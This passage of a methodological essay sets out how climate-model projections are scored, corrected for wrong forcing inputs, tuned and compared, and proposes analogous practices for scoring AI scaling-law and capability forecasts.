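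### Correcting for wrong inputs

A climate projection can be wrong because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. Only the first is a fault in the physics, and nobody can expect a climate scientist to foresee economic growth and treaties. So Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection twice.

The first score compares projected and observed warming over time. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little.

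The second score allows for errors in the forcing, the outside influence on the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. It uses the implied transient climate response (TCR), which is the warming per unit of forcing, scaled to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied TCR = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming over the period, ΔF is the increase in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.6 °C while the forcing rises by 1.2 watts per square metre, the implied response is 1.85 °C. Hausfather and colleagues calculated the implied response for each model and for the real world. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

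The best-known case is the model that James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published in 1988. Their Scenario B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible of three, projected 54 percent more warming than occurred. But its forcing also grew 27 percent faster than the real forcing, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Correcting for this leaves the model's response about 21 percent too strong (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21) and raises its skill score from 0.48 to 0.79. Part of the remaining excess arises because the models' figures are air temperatures everywhere, while the records use water temperature over the sea, which makes the models look roughly 7 percent too warm.

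| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing | Error in the assumed forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 | Grew 97% too fast |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 | Grew 27% too fast |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 | Almost constant after 2000 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 | Grew 55% too fast |
| Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 | Too low, carbon dioxide only |
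| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 | Too low, carbon dioxide only |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 | |

The correction raised eight of the 17 skill scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged. Several models from the 1970s had predicted temperature well because two errors cancelled. Their makers assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the heat the ocean takes up, which made the response too strong. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

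The count of 14 is also somewhat generous. Uncertainty about the real forcing, mainly from aerosols (small airborne particles that cool the planet), widens the intervals and makes the test easier to pass. Manabe's projection passes with a skill score of only 0.51. Still, the five projections that became consistent after the correction all gained skill too, so wider intervals can't fully explain the change.

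Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, defended the correction in a 2019 post on a climate science blog, *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* In the comments, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied that Hansen's forecast had "overshot the mark", and that the successive projections could not all be right because they disagreed with one another. The first objection is fair for anyone who planned around Scenario B, because a planner needs to know the actual warming. The second fails because projections with different forcings can disagree about the warming and still agree about how the climate responds to forcing. A forecast should therefore get one score for the warming it predicted and another for the response to forcing it implied.

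The same correction works for AI. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score to rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and expects compute to grow 16-fold. The forecast gain is 10 × log₁₀ 16, or 12 points. The score does rise by 12 points, but compute grew only 6.25-fold:

implied slope = 12/log₁₀ 6.25 ≈ 15 points per tenfold increase

The forecast was right for the wrong reason, as Mitchell's was. Given the true compute, the forecaster's method would have predicted a rise of 8 points. If compute grows 16-fold next time and the slope stays at 15, the score will rise by 18 points, but the method will predict 12.

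Schmidt warns that the correction is not straightforward in climate science, because different forcings have different effects per watt and the true forcing is uncertain. Training compute has both problems. An operation used for reinforcement learning may raise a score by more or less than one used for pretraining, and outsiders often have to guess the total. The correction also assumes a linear relationship, which failed for Hansen's Scenario C because temperature keeps rising for a while after forcing levels off. For AI, the assumption would fail near a benchmark's ceiling, where a forecaster should convert scores to log-odds before calculating a slope.

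An implied slope of 15 also doesn't show why the score rose so fast. Better algorithms could be responsible, and nobody measures those directly. Climate scientists have a similar difficulty with aerosols. According to *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020), a model that overstates both the response to greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols can match the total warming to date. The error is visible in the timing, because the model produces too little warming before 1980 and too much afterwards. AI forecasters could compare models trained with the same compute a year apart, since compute can't explain any difference between them.

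This correction would probably improve AI scorecards more than any other climate practice. It requires forecasters to publish their assumed inputs with their forecasts, and developers to eventually disclose the actual inputs.

### A harder baseline

The skill scores above measure each projection against a forecast of no change. That forecast was plausible in 1970, because scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades, but it was a weak baseline by 2001. Tokarska and colleagues put the warming between 1981 and 2017 at about 0.19 °C per decade, and by 2001 anyone could have extended the trend. The skill score of 0.81 for the IPCC's 2001 projection therefore doesn't show that the models did better than a straight-line extrapolation would have.

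No change has always been a weak baseline for AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* instead recommends trend extrapolation as the baseline for forecasts of compute and the things it requires, such as investment, data and electrical power. The choice of baseline makes a large difference to skill scores. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, METR's time horizon doubled almost four times in just under a year. A forecast of one doubling every four months would have had a skill score of 0.74 against no change, but only 0.55 against the seven-month doubling time that METR had already published. A forecaster who only repeated METR's trend would still have scored about 0.4 against no change.

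A trend baseline needs a start date. A line through all models since 2019 is much easier to beat than one through models since 2024, so the forecaster has to choose the period before seeing the outcome. A no-change forecast is still a useful minimum standard, and AI forecasts sometimes fail to beat it, as *AI 2027* did on SWE-bench in mid-2025.

### Tuning and double-counting

Climate models contain parameters that physics does not determine, such as how efficiently cloud droplets turn into rain, and modellers tune them to match observations. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, the philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013) argue that the same data can properly be used both to tune a model and to confirm it. They dispute the usual view that a match achieved by tuning can't count in the model's favour.

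Their argument is Bayesian. Suppose two types of curve compete to describe some data, and each type includes many specific curves. How well a type does depends on how probable it made the data:

Pr(data | type) = Σ Pr(data | curve) × Pr(curve | type)

The sum runs over all the curves of that type. The same data are used to find the best curve of each type, which is tuning, and to compare the types, which is confirmation. A type gains support if its curves fit better on average, or if the ones that fit were the more plausible ones to begin with. Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in published climate research. For example, Harvey and Kaufmann used one set of temperature records both to estimate the cooling from aerosols and to conclude that models with natural and human influences did better than models with human influences alone.

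The usual worry about tuning is that a flexible model can fit anything, but the formula already penalises flexibility. Suppose a plain power law includes 10 equally plausible curves. One gives the data a probability of 0.2 and the rest practically none, so the average is 0.02. A broken power law includes 1,000 curves, of which five give the data a probability of 0.3, for an average of 0.0015. The broken power law includes the closest fit, but the data favour the plain one by about 13 to 1. (Steele and Werndl avoid this issue by comparing types of equal complexity, because statisticians disagree about how to treat the unequal case.)

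Scaling researchers rarely meet the conditions for this defence. They would have to judge how plausible each curve is without relying on the data, but most look at their runs before choosing a formula. Steele and Werndl warn against counting evidence again if it has already shaped these plausibility judgements. Researchers would also need either a complete list of possible curves or a probability for "none of the above", which includes every curve that bends beyond the largest run.

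Steele and Werndl add that if past data are uninformative about the new conditions, holding some of the data back for testing won't help.

In reply, Frisch's *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014) defends a milder form of the usual view. A successful prediction can count for more than a fit to known data, because it can be evidence of good features in the model that are hard to detect otherwise. Frisch's position suits scaling laws better. In the experiments by Porian and colleagues, for example, the poor extrapolation of the loss was a sign that the small models were badly tuned, a problem that a close fit had hidden.

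In *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) later conceded that cross-validation gives unseen data a special role. Cross-validation repeatedly leaves out some of the data and predicts it from the rest. However, it relies on the same assumption as conformal prediction, and a much larger planned training run violates that assumption.

Many modellers avoid the problem by keeping some observations out of their tuning. Gavin Schmidt's post *Tuning in to climate models* (2016) describes a survey of modelling groups. Nearly all of them tuned the balance between incoming and outgoing radiation, but about half did not tune to changes over time, such as the warming trend, so that they could test the model on them later. A news article in *Science* had quoted the modeller Isaac Held as saying that all models had tuned to the twentieth-century record. Schmidt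 replied that the simulated warming over that century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, far too wide a range for precise tuning. It is harder to rule out that modellers discarded versions that matched the record poorly. In a comment on the post, the climate scientist Julia Hargreaves recalled that modellers in Japan would at most throw out a version whose results were embarrassingly bad.

AI developers could adopt this practice with almost no extra effort. A team could tune its learning rates on web text and not check the loss on computer code until the final test. A second sample of web text would be too similar to the first to test much. The team would also publish a list of everything it tuned, including the runs it discarded.

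Comparisons between designs need similar care. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) replaced the part of a climate model that simulates cloud particles, then retuned both the old and new versions to compare them fairly. It still could not rule out that either version would do better with a different tuning method. Likewise, if two AI architectures are trained with one shared learning rate, either might do better with a different rate.

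### Shared experiments and related models

Since the 1990s, climate modelling groups have run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateBench v2.0*, use several of these experiments in a new set of tests for climate models. Each has a plausible AI counterpart:

| Climate experiment | What it isolates | AI counterpart |
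|---|---|---|
| Long run under constant pre-industrial conditions | Drift and natural variability | The same small run repeated with many random seeds |
| Run of the period since 1850 with shared forcings | Differences between models | Every developer's recipe on the same text at the same compute budgets |
| Sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide | Strength of the response | The same abrupt change for every recipe, such as four times as many passes over the data |
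| Past aerosols alone | The effect of one influence | A change to one part of the recipe, such as the data filter |

A project like this could use budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP and hold out a run at 10²² for everyone to predict. It would produce the kind of data that Choshen and colleagues had to assemble from models trained for other purposes. Participation would be the main obstacle, as it is in climate science. Watson-Parris and colleagues examined 60 CMIP models, and only seven had every output that their entry tests require. AI companies would also worry that even small runs reveal something about their training recipes.

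Analysts have traditionally given every CMIP model the same weight, although evidence has accumulated against this. Tokarska and colleagues point out that an average can be wrong if many models share a bias or if some are near-duplicates of others. If the errors of 20 forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasts. Forecasts from different companies' ladders of language models probably have strongly correlated errors, because most ladders use transformers, web text and some version of the Chinchilla formula. Agreement among these forecasts is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

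Tokarska and colleagues also show how to narrow an ensemble using recent data. Among the latest models, those that simulated faster warming between 1981 and 2014 also had a stronger transient response (a correlation of 0.74 across two generations of models). Many of the latest models simulated faster warming than was observed, and adjusting for this lowered the median response from 1.95 to 1.60 °C. To apply this method to AI, researchers would test whether model families that miss their forecasts at medium size also miss them in the same direction at large size. If so, a medium-sized run could correct the forecast for a large one. The test would require dozens of families with consistent recipes, which is another reason for a shared project.

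The most recent climate models can also be tested on observations made after 2014, because the shared CMIP simulations of the past end that year and the models' makers tuned them to earlier data. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore reserve all later observations for testing, and forbid anyone who submits a machine-learning model from training on them. To measure how much those observations help, they treated one detailed climate model as the real world and used a simpler one to predict its warming by 2050. Adding the period from 2015 to 2025 halved the variance of the prediction, which makes the typical error about 30 percent smaller. Almost all the improvement came from how warm the decade was compared with earlier years, and the trend within the decade was too noisy to help.

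The climate researchers do not rank models by a single number from a single decade, because it can show that a model is inconsistent with the record but not which of the consistent models is best. Scorecards for one year of AI progress have the same limit.

AI forecasters could adopt a common cutoff date too. It would have to apply both to the runs used in a backtest and to any language model that helps choose the formula, because the model's training data may include information about the outcome.

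### Forecasts restarted from the past

Most long climate simulations aren't designed to reproduce the weather or ocean conditions of a particular year. Those conditions matter for forecasts of the next decade, so climate scientists start the model from the observed state of the ocean and atmosphere. To test the method, they start it from the conditions observed in many past years and compare each run with what followed.

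These runs have a characteristic fault. A model started from real conditions drifts back towards its own preferred climate, which may be, say, half a degree too cold. The drift is similar from one start date to the next, so scientists can measure and subtract it:

drift(τ) = average over past start dates of (forecast − observation) at τ years after the start

For a fair test, they leave the forecast being corrected out of the average.

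AI forecasters already do the first half of this when they run backtests with successive cutoff dates, like those by Epoch AI and by Pimpale and colleagues. They could do the second half by averaging the errors at each forecast distance and subtracting that average from the next forecast. For scaling laws, the distance would be the extrapolation factor instead of time. Suppose a team refits its law at three cutoffs, extrapolates a hundredfold each time, and predicts losses that are too low by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 percent. Correcting each forecast by the average error of the other two would leave errors of at most 0.15 percent.

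The correction depends on the error staying the same. Drift in a climate model comes from a fixed fault in a fixed model, but a scaling law's error may come from a bend in the curve that the team has only begun to see. The risk is greater for forecasts by date. Someone who concluded from 2024 and 2025 that time-horizon forecasts always come in too low would raise the next one, which would make it worse if progress then slowed. The correction is reasonable when the training recipe is fixed and there are several past extrapolations to average, but risky otherwise.

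### Ancient climates

Instruments have recorded only a narrow range of climates, so scientists also test models on the distant past. Watson-Parris and colleagues use the Last Interglacial, 127,000 years ago, the peak of the last ice age, 21,000 years ago, and a milder period 6,000 years ago. Scientists infer the temperatures of those periods from indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of sediments. Watson-Parris and colleagues cite findings that models in which doubled carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 5 °C or less than 2 °C tend to produce ancient climates that conflict with this evidence.

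Testing models against the ancient climate record carries over to AI only in part. That record includes warm periods as well as ice ages, so it can test how a climate model handles warming. AI has no such record, because every past AI model is smaller than the next large one will be.

Researchers can test a formula under unusual conditions at small scale, for example with only 5 training tokens per parameter, with 64 passes over the same text, or on particle collisions instead of language. A formula that predicts accurately under these conditions probably describes the effects of data and model size correctly within the range tested, but it could still fail at the next order of magnitude.

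Perfect-model experiments, a related climate test, carry over better. Scientists treat a simulation as the real world, train a machine-learning model on the simulation's past and test its predictions against the simulation's known future. Czech and colleagues did much the same when they tested the parabola method on losses generated from a known formula. In a stronger version, one team would generate curves from several formulas, some with a bend far beyond the visible data, and another team would forecast the curves without knowing which formula produced each one.

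### Where the comparison breaks down

Four differences could limit how much AI forecasters can borrow from climate science, and some of them are smaller than they look.

Climate models have to obey conservation laws, and scaling laws have no equivalent constraint. Watson-Parris and colleagues reject any model whose energy budget does not balance closely enough, because checking that a model obeys physical law is the best available substitute for testing it on the actual future. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) describes methods that preserve physical relationships as the climate changes, so that machine-learning models work better outside their training data.

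No such principle relates a small language model's loss to a large one's. Known limits, such as the loss from blind guessing, can rule out a formula, but they don't help choose between forecasts of 2.68 and 2.72 for the invented run. The contrast is only partial, because climate models also contain many relationships fitted to limited observations. Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that this increasingly risks overfitting the models to the present climate.

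Unlike a thermometer, an exam-style benchmark stops being useful once models score near its maximum, so a single exam can't provide a long record. Sarma and colleagues give the example of the MMLU exam, on which GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many later models cluster in the high 80s, so the exam barely separates them. But loss on a fixed text has no comparable ceiling, and an index that links many benchmarks, like Epoch AI's, can continue after any one of them is exhausted. Temperature records also need care. Hausfather and colleagues had to use five of them, and none measured quite what climate models report.

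The third difference is that developers react to forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues list among the limitations of AI forecasting. Governments react to forecasts too. They restricted many halocarbons after scientists warned about the ozone layer, and Scenario B's assumptions about those gases proved too high. Climate scientists handle this by making forecasts conditional on emissions, which works because a treaty changes the forcing but not how the atmosphere responds to it.

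AI developers can also change how loss responds to compute. After the Chinchilla results, they trained smaller models on more text, and a given amount of compute then produced a lower loss. Correcting a forecast's inputs can't account for that change. This objection is much stronger against forecasts by calendar date than against a forecast for a single training run whose recipe stays fixed throughout, where it is weak.

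Large, independent training runs are also few. Marin had completed only three registered forecasts by the autumn of 2026, all by the same team. But climate scientists have only one Earth, and every model in the comparison by Hausfather and colleagues was tested against the same half-century of weather. AI already has more separate outcomes to test forecasts against, but it lacks a long, public record of one system, because each developer keeps changing its models and many disclose little about them.

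AI researchers can also repeat real cases of what they study, whereas climate scientists can rerun a simulation but not the real twentieth century. A small language model is a real case, and a developer can retrain it many times, changing one setting or only the random seed. Caballero and colleagues used such repetition to average out noise, and Metz used it to trace a bad learning rate. Repeating small runs won't expose faults that appear only at large scale, as the one Metz traced did. But developers can use it to learn how much of a miss could be chance, which climate scientists can estimate only from their models.
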